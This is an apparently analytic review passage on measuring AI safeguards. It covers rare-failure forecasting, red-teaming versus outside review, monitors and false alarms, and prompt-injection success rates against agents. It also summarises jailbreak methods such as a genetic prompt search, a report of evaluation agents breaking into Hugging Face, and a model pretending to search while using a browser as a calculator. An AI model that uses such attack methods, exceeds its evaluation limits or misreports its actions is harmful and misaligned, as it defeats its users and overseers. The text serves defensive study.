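Direct testing needs so many trials that researchers have looked for ways to extrapolate from small tests. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query that produced a safe answer once may still have a small probability of producing a harmful one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure this probability, p, for each of a few hundred test queries and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p). Among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it to predict how likely the riskiest query in a much larger deployment is to produce a harmful answer.

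Most of the tests involved requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. Forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. Of the misuse forecasts that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were that close. The method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. However, its average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or about fiftyfold, which suggests that some forecasts were off by far more.

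Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular sentence or keyword, which takes little compute but is only a proxy for how likely the model is to give a useful harmful answer. Jones and colleagues got much smaller errors in a limited test that sampled whole answers. They drew test and deployment queries from the same source and did not study what happens when the kind of query changes, as it does when an attacker adapts to the model.

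Estimating the probability for a single query is expensive if the failure is rare. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the cost by creating an unsafe version of the model that produces harmful answers more often. They sample answers from the unsafe version and weight each harmful one by how much less likely the real model is to give it:

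estimated probability = average of (1 if harmful, otherwise 0) × (probability under the real model / probability under the unsafe one)

This method, called importance sampling, let them estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. They also found that asking each query only once misses much of the risk. Two of the models they tested, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful queries when asked once. After 10,000 attempts per query, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of the queries, and Qwen to 64%.

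Ordinary rewordings of a query often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A low estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence that the model will rarely give a harmful answer to other wordings, and a developer who tests a fix only on the originally reported wording may wrongly conclude that it worked. Angell and colleagues also needed access to the model's internals, which outside reviewers often lack, and relied on an AI judge that can make mistakes.

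Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, address how to tell whether a fix worked. In their main example, they trained a model to compare secret tokens without leaking information through timing. Two thousand trials before training and two thousand after would typically show no failures, so the developer couldn't tell whether the training had helped. Measuring both failure rates directly took a few hundred thousand trials.

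Their less demanding method uses how the training changed the probability of each next word. They reverse these changes, and keep going past the original model, until failures become common enough to count. They then label about 1,000 answers at one point along this path, calculate how fast the failure rate is changing there, and extend a line with that slope back to the original and trained models to estimate their failure rates. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct testing, including some for failures that occur only a few times in 100,000 trials. One estimate was about eight times too low and another five times too high.

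Importance sampling on the same answers did well when a failure could take only one form. On some longer pieces of code, the amplified model rarely produced the kinds of failure that the real model produces, and the estimates were then as low as about an eightieth of the true rate. These results all come from one small model, Qwen3-8B, and short coding tasks with fixed prompts, so it isn't clear how well the method would work for conversations or for long tasks with tools.

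Williams and colleagues forecast a new model's misbehaviour without extrapolating. They take real conversations with an earlier model, remove the last answer from each and have the new model write a replacement. Their forecast for each kind of misbehaviour is its frequency in these replacements. After release, they compare the forecast with the frequency in real conversations. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series.

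This simulation predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the tests made from difficult prompts on the same kinds of disallowed content. It did less well against the simple forecast that each behaviour would stay as common as it was with the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat that forecast in 11 of 20 categories but was no better on average. Its advantage was clearer for behaviours that changed substantially, where it had smaller errors in 8 of 11 categories. These cases matter most, but a developer doesn't know in advance which behaviours will change.

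The largest error was a factor of 21. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations of GPT-5.4 using a browser as a calculator while pretending to search, and the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real software environments. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They acknowledge that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million.

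An estimate that is off by a factor of three can still show that a fix cut failures tenfold, but it is usually too imprecise to rank red-teaming against review. In the worked example, there would be 9.5 failures a year without the red team and 7.6 without the reviewers, so the first figure is only 25% higher. Estimating both figures with the same method may help, because some errors then cancel out.

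### A second method or more of the first

A developer with money for one more round of testing can repeat the red-teaming or add a different method, such as outside review. Littlewood and colleagues worked out when each choice is better. Let a be the chance that method A misses a particular flaw and b the chance that method B misses it, with averages taken over all flaws and weighted by the failures they cause. The share of failures that remains is

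after using A twice: average of a²

after using A and B: average of a × b

As in the difficulty model of shared failures, a second round of the same method removes less than its overall miss probability suggests.

Suppose half the flaws are easy to find and half are hard, and the red team in the worked example misses 10% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones, or 40% overall. The table compares a second round of red-teaming with different groups of reviewers, each of which misses 50% of flaws overall.

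| Added to one round of red-teaming | Flaws that survive | Failures a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 7.6 |
| Second round of red-teaming | 25% | 4.75 |
| Reviewers who miss 50% of each half | 20% | 3.8 |
| Reviewers who miss 20% of the easy half and 80% of the hard half | 29% | 5.5 |
| Reviewers who miss 80% of the easy half and 20% of the hard half | 11% | 2.1 |

Reviewers who struggle with the same flaws as the red team are less useful than a second round of red-teaming. Reviewers with the opposite strengths are more than twice as useful as a second round, judged by the failures left over. Reviewers who do equally well on both halves of the flaws are better than a second round if they miss fewer than 62.5% of them, even though the red team misses only 40%.

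If using method A twice would leave the same share of failures as using method B twice, then using each once always leaves fewer failures, unless every flaw is exactly as hard to find with A as with B. Littlewood and colleagues extend this result to more than two methods. When the methods are equally good in this sense, a developer should divide the work among them as evenly as possible. The developer can try to make the methods comparable by adjusting the effort spent on each.

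They illustrated the model with an experiment on railway signalling software, in which other researchers trained 88 computer science students, half to check code and half to test it by running it. Each student examined two programs, each with eight planted faults taken from real signalling work. The final data came from 27 checkers and 36 testers.

| Share of faults missed | Program 1 | Program 2 |
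|---|---|---|
| One code check | 41.2% | 44.0% |
| One test | 47.2% | 49.3% |
| Two code checks | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two tests | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One check and one test | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One check and one test, if misses were independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

On both programs, using both methods missed fewer faults than repeating either one, even though checking was the better method overall. This was true on the first program even though faults that were hard for checkers to find tended slightly to be hard for testers too. The figures for two rounds are calculated from the students' individual results, since nobody examined a program after someone else had. The table counts all faults equally, so it shows the share of faults missed, not the share of failures.

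A developer can't repeat such an experiment for every new system, but may be able to reuse results for broad classes of flaw. The checkers missed 70% of faults that involved a particular labelling rule and 33% of the others, while the testers missed 29% and 55%. For a new program with faults split equally between the two classes, Littlewood and colleagues calculate that two tests would miss 19.2% of faults, while one test and one check would miss 19.4%. They conclude that repeating a method is slightly better in this case. However, their calculation assumes that all faults within a class are equally hard to find, which understates how many two tests would miss. With the variation in their own data included, two tests would miss about 23%, and using both methods would be better.

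For AI, developers could collect the same data by having a red team and outside reviewers search for the same planted flaws, then recording which flaws each group misses. A natural start would be to group the flaws into classes such as fraud and weapons, but flaws within a class might differ too much for the classes to be useful, and new models may well have new classes of flaw.

### What outside testers of frontier models have found

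Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test advanced AI systems in cooperation with developers. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), OpenAI reports that CAISI found two new security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's engineers at first thought attackers couldn't exploit them. CAISI demonstrated an attack that worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. In response, OpenAI made engineering fixes, changed how it enforces its policies, and trained its filters further.

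Anthropic describes similar work in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). One finding led it to restructure a safeguard instead of patching only the reported weakness. Such a change can prevent failures from undiscovered flaws, which a count of fixed findings would leave out.

These accounts are good evidence that outside testers find flaws that developers miss, and that developers act on at least some of the reports. But both accounts come from the developers, who chose what to publish, and neither gives the number of flaws the testers missed or the rate of serious failures before and after the changes.

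AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) instead measures the effort needed to bypass safeguards. Its testers bypassed the safeguards of every system they examined, but in tests on biological misuse, the expert time required rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. This is an improvement, and effort is easier to measure than a failure rate. To estimate how many failures this prevents, an analyst would need to know how many attackers would give up between ten minutes and seven hours, and how often successful attackers share their methods.

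The simulations by Williams and colleagues suggest that outside reviewers could come closer to estimating a failure rate without access to a company's private logs. They repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. When forecasting which of two models would misbehave less, the simulations using public data were right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Reviewers could run such a simulation before and after a developer responds to their report to see whether common kinds of misbehaviour had become rarer, but it wouldn't detect the rarest and most serious ones.

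If failures fall after a review, that doesn't prove the review caused the fall, because developers change many things between releases. Measuring the review's effect requires comparing the reviewed system with similar ones that weren't reviewed.

### Randomised trials of auditors and inspectors

Researchers have made this comparison in other industries. The best-known trial, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013), took place in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, which gave auditors a reason to report what their clients wanted.

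The trial ran for two years and included 473 plants. Duflo and colleagues randomly selected about half for a new system. Each of these plants was randomly assigned an auditor, who was paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate reports. The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

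Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution. The repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%, so the auditors had missed at least 88% of the violations. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard, and the plants they audited cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average.

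The trial is strong evidence that who chooses and pays an auditor can matter more than the auditor's skill, since auditors from the same profession, using the same instruments, produced very different reports. It changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the fixed fee, the repeat measurements or the bonus.

More inspection doesn't always help as much. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same four economists reported another trial in Gujarat, in which the regulator doubled its inspections of randomly selected plants, but these plants complied only slightly more often. The regulator was already targeting the plants it suspected of the worst pollution, whereas the extra inspections went to plants chosen at random.

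*Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) measured workplace accidents directly. It compared 409 California workplaces that the state's safety agency had chosen at random for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% in the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%, so counting injuries alone would have made inspection look much less valuable.

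The lesson about incentives probably transfers best to AI, because many developers also choose and pay their assessors. Ghanem and Al-Bander include control over the auditor among the properties on which they grade audits. The sizes of the effects don't transfer. Engineers in Gujarat could check an auditor's report by repeating the measurement, but nobody has a complete list of an AI system's flaws to compare with a reviewer's report. The Indian plants also faced a regulator that could penalise them, and an honest report has less effect on a developer that can ignore it. Pollution and injuries are common enough to compare across a few hundred sites, but serious AI failures are rarer and there are few developers.

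A smaller trial would still be possible. A developer with many products, or a regulator, could assign reviewers at random, pay them from a common fund and have a second team repeat a sample of the reviews. The second team could also search for planted flaws, which would serve as known answers, as repeat measurements did in the Gujarat trial. The researchers would probably have to include minor failures in their count, then judge whether whatever reduces those also reduces serious ones.

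## Estimating what filters and monitors stop

Filters and monitors are easier to test than reviewers, because a developer can switch one off in a test copy of the system and repeat the same attacks. To prevent a serious failure, a monitor has to receive the harmful event, recognise it, and trigger a response before the harm happens. With coverage c, detection rate d among the events it checks, and probability r that the response to a detected event comes in time,

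share of harmful events stopped = c × d × r

In the worked example, c and d are both 90%, and r has so far been 100%. The monitor therefore stops 81% of the 20 harmful events a year that get past testing, which leaves 3.8.

### Coverage and response time

A safeguard can't stop a failure where it isn't running, however good its detection is. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI believes, based on tests it ran afterwards, that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. If so, the problem was that those safeguards weren't running in the evaluation. This is the company's own judgement about a hypothetical, so it deserves some caution.

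A safeguard can also respond too late. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One filter checks an answer while the model is writing it and cuts it off if it becomes harmful. During testing, an outside attacker seemed to defeat the whole system because a software error let up to 128 more tokens (word fragments) through after the filter had detected the harmful text.

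Monitors that rely on people are much slower. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity in training runs and evaluations where its more capable models use tools. If the activity looks like a breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The pause could therefore come about an hour after detection.

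Suppose the monitor in the worked example has the same one-hour delay, and the harm from a flaw takes zero to four hours to occur, with every time equally likely. The response comes in time for 75% of detected events. The monitor stops 61% of harmful events instead of 81%, and serious failures rise from 3.8 to about 7.9 a year. Cutting the delay to half an hour would prevent 2.0 of these failures, compared with 1.4 for perfect detection with the old delay.

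Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, make a similar separation for losses:

expected loss = chance of a failure × chance that the failure causes harm × average size of the harm

They argue that developers spend too much on the first factor and too little on the second, which depends on how quickly people detect a failure and whether they can override the system or shut it down. Their main example is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a software update reactivated old code. They calculate that stronger oversight would have cut the expected loss by 83% and better testing by 90%. They assumed the failure probabilities behind these percentages, so the percentages can't show which measure was better.

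A faster shutdown would also have made this failure less severe, but it might not have reduced the number of serious failures. If Knight's losses grew steadily, stopping after five minutes would have limited them to about $49 million, which would still count as serious under a threshold of, say, $10 million.

### Why most alarms are false

A filter usually scores each use and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful events but also flags more harmless ones, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold. In more than 3,000 estimated hours of attacks on an early version of Anthropic's filters, no attacker got usable answers to all ten target questions. But Sharma and colleagues report that this version also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

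To compare filters fairly, a developer can set each one to the same false-alarm rate and count the attacks that get through. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set two later versions of their filter to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection. On Anthropic's own traffic, these versions refused 0.073% and 0.038%. A developer therefore has to measure the false-alarm rate on the traffic the filter will check.

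Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when harmful events are rare. The system in the worked example handles ten million uses a year, and the monitor checks nine million of them. According to the earlier cost table, extending the monitor to another half a million uses would add 1,000 false alarms, which implies a false-alarm rate of 0.2%.

| | Harmful uses a year | Harmless uses a year |
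|---|---|---|
| Checked by the monitor | 18 | about 9,000,000 |
| Alarm | 16.2 | about 18,000 |
| No alarm | 1.8 | about 8,982,000 |

Only about one alarm in 1,100 is real, although the monitor judges 90% of harmful uses and 99.8% of harmless ones correctly. In general, if b is the share of checked uses that are harmful and f is the false-alarm rate,

share of alarms that are real = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

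Here b is two in a million. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1.8 in a million. Computer security researchers have known about this problem since at least 2000, when Stefan Axelsson described it for systems that detect intruders.

If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, staff will spend 3,000 hours a year finding 16 real events. If they get used to false alarms and dismiss a tenth of the real ones, serious failures rise from 3.8 to 5.4 a year. Automatically blocking every flagged use avoids this, but it also refuses the 18,000 legitimate requests that set off false alarms.

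A cascade reduces the problem by sending only suspicious uses to a more accurate check. In the latest system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, a detector that needs very little computing power reads the model's internal activity during every conversation and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The system refused 0.05% of production traffic and used about a fortieth of the computing power that a single large classifier would need to check everything.

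Suppose the monitor in the worked example were replaced by a two-stage cascade. The first stage flags 95% of harmful uses and 5% of harmless ones, and passes only those to the second stage. Of the uses it receives, the second stage confirms 95% of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones. Overall detection stays at about 90%, while false alarms fall from 18,000 to 4,500. The second stage never receives the harmful uses that the first stage misses, so they are a coverage gap for the second stage.

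### Comparisons with safeguards on and off

Anthropic has published several tests of the same model with and without safeguards. In the main automated test by Sharma and colleagues, improved filters reduced the success rate of attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to under 5%. The attacks asked for help with chemical weapons and included methods absent from the filters' training data. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the filters raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. They also increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. The researchers had discarded attacks that failed even against a model without safety training, so the 86% covers only attacks that could work.

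Anthropic also tested prompt injection against browser agents, which operate a web browser for a user, with an attacker that combined many known techniques. Its older safeguards lowered the attacker's success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%. With two to three thousand attempts per figure, that difference could easily be chance. Improved safeguards lowered the rate to 1.4%. For Opus 4.8, safeguards reduced the rate from 31.5% to 0.5%, according to VentureBeat's report on Anthropic's May 2026 system card, a document about a model's capabilities and safety. The later test used different attacks, so its higher starting rate doesn't mean that the newer model was weaker.

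In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports tests on coding agents. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. The safeguards were probes, which check outside material for hidden instructions before the model acts on it.

| Test | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chemical weapons | 86% | under 5% | over 17 |
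| Claude Opus 4.5, browser | 8.0% | 1.4% | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, browser | 31.5% | 0.5% | 63 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% | 2.09% | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 0.18% | 3.1 |

In the coding tests, the probes stopped about the same proportion of successful attacks on both models, but this amounted to 4.9 attacks per hundred attempts on Opus 4.8 and only 0.4 on Opus 5. If a better model leaves fewer attacks for the probes to stop, improving the probes becomes less valuable.

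Measuring safeguards by adding them one at a time can also mislead. In a sample of attacks from the outside testers, Sharma and colleagues found that 16% succeeded against a model without safety training and 14% against one with it. Adding a filter on the user's messages lowered the rate to 2%, and adding another on the model's answers lowered it to 0.5%. Removing the filter on answers would quadruple the number of successful attacks, even though adding it lowered the rate by only 1.5 percentage points. These figures can't show what removing the filter on messages would do, because that requires a test with only the filter on answers.

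The best filters also let through too few successful attacks to compare precisely. Cunningham and colleagues counted attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight weapons questions. Testers found 13 in 695,000 attempts against the older filters and one in 198,000 against the latest system. At the older rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 successful attacks on average, with about a 12% chance of at most one. The latest system is probably better, but the attack counts alone don't prove it, and the two systems protected different models.

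### From a test result to failures per year

A success rate from a test is only one of the numbers needed to estimate how often serious failures happen:

serious failures a year = attacks a year × share that succeed × share of successes that cause serious harm

At a success rate of 0.5%, a thousand attacks a year would result in five successes, and a million would result in 5,000. The test doesn't measure how many attacks occur or what share of successes cause serious harm. For instance, an attacker who hijacks a browser agent may find nothing worth stealing.

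The number of attempts per target matters too. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test in which strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred would succeed about 99% of the time. The gap suggests that some targets are much harder to attack than others. Developers therefore can't calculate the success rate of repeated attempts from that of a single attempt.

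Safeguards also look less important when attackers can make many attempts. In the coding tests of Opus 4.8, removing the probes multiplied successful attempts by 3.4, but the number of scenarios in which at least one of 200 attempts succeeded rose only from 15 to 23, a factor of 1.5. VentureBeat reports a similar result for Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its graphical interface. Attackers succeeded within 200 attempts 57.1% of the time with safeguards and 78.6% without them, a factor of 1.4.

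Either factor could serve as a risk achievement worth (RAW). The factor per attempt suits one malicious web page that reaches thousands of users once each, while the factor per scenario suits an attacker who can keep trying against one valuable target. Anthropic considers the second situation less typical, because real attackers usually don't know exactly what system they face and repeated attempts make detection more likely.

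The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on the browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios. By the three-divided-by-n rule, up to 2.3% of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable.

The number of attacks cancels out of a ranking by RAW, but the ranking still depends on which attacks the testers chose. Anthropic warns that testing against a fixed list of known attacks can give false confidence, because real attackers invent new ones.

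### Removing a stage or fixing its verdict

An ablation is an experiment that removes or alters one part of a system to measure how much that part contributes. The result of removing a part depends on what happens to the inputs it would have judged. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) demonstrated this in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, using a gateway that checks the inputs and tool requests of AI agents for prompt injection. Their own research group built the gateway, which let them alter every part of it but also left them to choose which experiments to run.

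The gateway has four tiers. One checks for known attack patterns, another compares each input's meaning with known kinds of attack, and a third sets the thresholds for what counts as borderline. The last tier, the arbitrator, is a small neural network that classifies the borderline inputs. By default, the gateway blocks anything still unresolved. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş ran the gateway on 25,000 prompts, half of them attacks, and counted how many final decisions changed when they altered the arbitrator.

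| Change to the arbitrator | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| Off, and the gateway treats borderline inputs as allowed | 674 |
| Off, and borderline inputs stay unresolved | 135 |
| Off, and the gateway uses its own fallback | 12 |
| Verdict always "harmless" | 140 |
| Verdict always "harmful" | 12 |
| Software fault in the arbitrator repaired | 55 |
| Much stronger classifier in its place | 16 |

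The three ways of switching the arbitrator off differ by up to a factor of 56 in how many decisions they change. In the version that changed 674 decisions, a later check still blocked 6,767 of the 7,453 borderline inputs and let the rest through. The fallback, which treats every borderline input as harmful, corrected 12 decisions and worsened none, so under this definition of switching off, the gateway was slightly better without its arbitrator.

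Fixing the verdict, which the study calls constant substitution, measures only the influence of the arbitrator's verdicts because the rest of the gateway stays in place. A "harmless" verdict releases an input only if a separate rule also allows it, while a "harmful" verdict always blocks it. The rule allowed release for 152 inputs. The gateway would block the other 7,301 whatever the verdict, so changing the verdicts could alter at most 152 decisions.

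All 152 were attacks, so a perfect arbitrator would have labelled every one harmful, as the constant verdict does, and could have corrected only the 12 that the existing arbitrator let through. Better classifiers therefore barely helped. Repairing the fault turned the arbitrator from worse than guessing into a fairly good classifier, but the gateway missed 41 more attacks because the repaired arbitrator labelled more inputs harmless. The stronger classifier correctly labelled 202 harmless inputs that the gateway had wrongly referred to it, but the gateway blocked them all anyway.

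When Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş put the same strong classifier in the tier that compares meanings, 1,015 decisions changed, detection improved, and false alarms fell. That tier helps decide which inputs count as borderline, so its output can affect the outcome.

The arbitrator had little influence partly because 97% of the inputs that reached it from the earlier tiers were attacks. In a simulated cascade of public classifiers, where slightly under half of the borderline inputs were attacks, the arbitrator made 972 more correct decisions than a constant "harmful" verdict. Removal and substitution gave results of similar size in that simulation. The researchers also examined the code of SafeHarness, another group's defence, and found that it flags every suspicious input before its language model judges it, so the model's verdict can't change the flag.

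The study is good evidence that removing a component can give a misleading estimate of its contribution. It is weaker evidence of how often this happens, because most of its prompts came from the group's own generator and the public cascade was only a simulation. Still, researchers measured contributions by removing or isolating components for 16 of the 19 layered defences in a sample. They never fixed a component's verdict to a constant, and they stated what happened to a removed component's inputs in only one case.

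### The same guardrails around different models

The effect of a safeguard may also depend on the model it protects. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) simulated the control room of a nuclear power plant with a team of AI operators. An attacker sent the team misleading messages over up to ten turns. The attack succeeded if the plant lost a critical safety function, so the researchers didn't need another AI to judge the harm. They tested the team with and without ten layers of guardrails, such as a rule that two operators must approve important actions. They also varied whether the team had an AI safety adviser and whether the plant started in normal operation or during an accident.

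The table gives the attacker's success rate without and then with the guardrails, for two models. Each rate comes from about 72 sessions.

| Plant and adviser | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, with adviser | 18.1% → 1.4% | 33.3% → 43.1% |
| Normal, no adviser | 26.4% → 20.8% | 38.2% → 33.3% |
| Accident, with adviser | 40.3% → 29.2% | 33.3% → 33.3% |
| Accident, no adviser | 23.6% → 29.2% | 40.8% → 44.4% |
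| Average change | −6.9 points | +2.1 points |

In normal operation with an adviser, the guardrails lowered the success rate by 16.7 percentage points for GPT-5.4-mini and raised it by 9.8 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. Lee and colleagues suggest that the guardrails work only when operators put their requests in a recognisable form, and that the Claude operators did so less often. They didn't test this explanation.

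The fall for GPT-5.4-mini is unlikely to be due to chance. The rise for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 24 successful attacks to 31, is weaker evidence, because a difference at least that large would appear about one time in four even if the guardrails did nothing. The researchers ran each configuration with only one random seed and generated new attacks for each model, so chance differences between the attacks may also have affected the results. When they replayed the same 149 recorded attacks against both models, the ranking reversed, with 11.4% succeeding against GPT-5.4-mini and 8.7% against Claude Haiku 4.5.

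Lee and colleagues' results suggest that a developer can't assume guardrails tested around one model will help another model equally, or at all. They also conclude that whether guardrails help or hurt depends on the model and not on the configuration. Their figures don't rule out the configuration, because the guardrails helped Claude Haiku 4.5 in one configuration and hurt GPT-5.4-mini in another.

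The safety adviser also changed how much the guardrails helped. For GPT-5.4-mini in normal operation, the guardrails prevented 5.6 successes per hundred sessions without the adviser and 16.7 with it. If each safeguard had cut the success rate by the same proportion with or without the other, the rate with both would have been about 14%, but the measured rate was 1.4%. During an accident, with no guardrails, the adviser raised the success rate from 23.6% to 40.3%.

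### The experiments a ranking needs

A developer deciding whether to drop a safeguard should test the system without it, handling the safeguard's inputs exactly as the real system would after the change. In the worked example, the figure of 20 failures a year without the monitor is for a product that lets every use continue unchecked. If the product instead stopped working whenever the monitor was off, there would be no failures, but nobody could use it.

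A developer can test whether a safeguard is worth improving by replacing its verdicts with a constant. In the worked example, fixing the monitor's verdict to "harmless" gives 20 failures a year, and fixing it to "harmful" gives 2.0 but blocks nine million uses. These are the failure rates that the importance measures use for a useless and a perfect monitor, so the developer can find both without building a better monitor. For the gateway's arbitrator, the two constants left 2,556 and 2,404 missed attacks, compared with 2,416 for the existing classifier. A perfect replacement would therefore have removed only 0.5% of the misses.

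Neither experiment shows how safeguards affect one another. To measure that, the developer should test every subset of the safeguards where practical, as Lee and colleagues did with the guardrails and the adviser. With three safeguards, this takes eight tests, and the results are also enough to calculate Shapley values. With seven, it would take 128 tests. A smaller plan for seven is to test the full system, then remove each safeguard alone and each pair, which takes 29 tests.

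To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in attack success from 33% to 23%, a developer needs roughly 300 sessions per configuration, about four times as many as in the control-room study. Testing eight configurations would take about 2,400 sessions. Replaying the same attacks in every configuration reduces noise, but favours whichever safeguards the attacks were not designed to defeat. The developer should also let attackers adapt to the safeguards that remain, at least in the configurations that decide the ranking.

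## Tests of whether AI safeguards fail independently

The worked example has so far used invented figures for how often safeguards miss the same things, but researchers have begun to measure this on real safeguards. In the fullest test, reported in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) put seven safeguards around a small language model and attacked them separately and together. They also attacked the model without any safeguard.

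### Three kinds of joint failure

"Failing together" can mean several things, because an attacker who meets a different safeguard can reword the attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish a harmful request, such as one for help with a crime, from the prompt, which is the exact wording the attacker uses. They then define three quantities:

- *Shared requests.* The attacker takes on each safeguard separately, with prompts designed to beat it. The researchers check whether the same requests get past both.
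- *Shared prompts.* Both safeguards receive the same prompt, and the researchers check whether both miss it. The earlier formula for joint misses uses this quantity.
- *The assembled stack.* The attacker takes on all the safeguards at once, and the researchers count what gets through.

None of these predicts the others. Suppose one filter stops all gibberish and another stops all harmful requests in fluent English. An attacker could get any harmful request past the first filter by writing it in fluent English, or past the second by writing it as gibberish, so the two filters would share every vulnerable request. But together they would stop every harmful prompt, because no single wording would get past both.

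### Attacking one safeguard at a time

The main target was Vicuna-7B-v1.5, an open model from 2023. Alotaibi and Ahmed chose it for its weak safety training, since they could study shared failures only if attacks sometimes succeeded. They used 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark.

The main attack was a genetic search. A program put framing sentences in front of the request, and in each of 30 generations it kept the most promising of 24 prompts and recombined them. The program had information on which safeguard it faced and adapted its prompts accordingly. In a second attack, another language model read the target's replies and rewrote its own prompts. The researchers ran each attack three times per safeguard, and an AI grader judged whether the answers were harmful.

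| Safeguard | How it works | Genetic attack succeeds | Rewriting attack succeeds | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Guard model | A separate AI model classifies prompts and answers | 3% | 19% | 26% |
| Perturbation | The model answers several copies of the prompt with random character changes, and the majority decides | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text that the model finds improbable | 72% | 24% | 8% |
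| Middle-layer probe | Classifies the model's internal activity | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Early-layer probe | Does the same at an earlier stage | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Token-anomaly filter | Blocks unusual text without using a model | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Refusal prompt | Adds an instruction that encourages refusal | 75% | 7% | 39% |

Against the genetic attack, only the guard model made a large difference. Perturbation helped a little, and the other five had no measurable effect.

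Alotaibi and Ahmed then calculated the miss correlation (phi) for each pair of safeguards, based on which requests got through. For the fifteen pairs without the guard model, phi ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. These figures alone do not show that the safeguards share serious weaknesses, because repeated attacks on the undefended model produced similar correlations. The researchers attacked that model three times, and the correlations between pairs of runs ranged from 0.564 to 0.658, with an average of 0.620. The highest figure for any pair of safeguards was only 0.026 above that average, and no pair was distinguishable from two attacks on the undefended model.

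Most of the correlation comes from some requests being harder than others. When Alotaibi and Ahmed controlled for how often each request succeeded against the undefended model, the average phi for these fifteen pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171, so difficulty explained 71% of the association. Using a second statistical method, they estimated that it explained 83%.

The safeguards' failures were correlated, with phi far from zero, probably because most of the safeguards did almost nothing. A safeguard that stops nothing fails whenever the model itself fails, so the failures of two such safeguards will correlate about as strongly as two attacks on the bare model do. The result doesn't show that any two mechanisms share a blind spot, because the same correlation appears with no safeguard in place.

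The six pairs that include the guard model had a phi between 0.01 and 0.11 because the guard missed so few requests that there was little to correlate. The experiment therefore can't show whether two *effective* safeguards would miss the same requests, which is what developers most want to know.

### The same prompts

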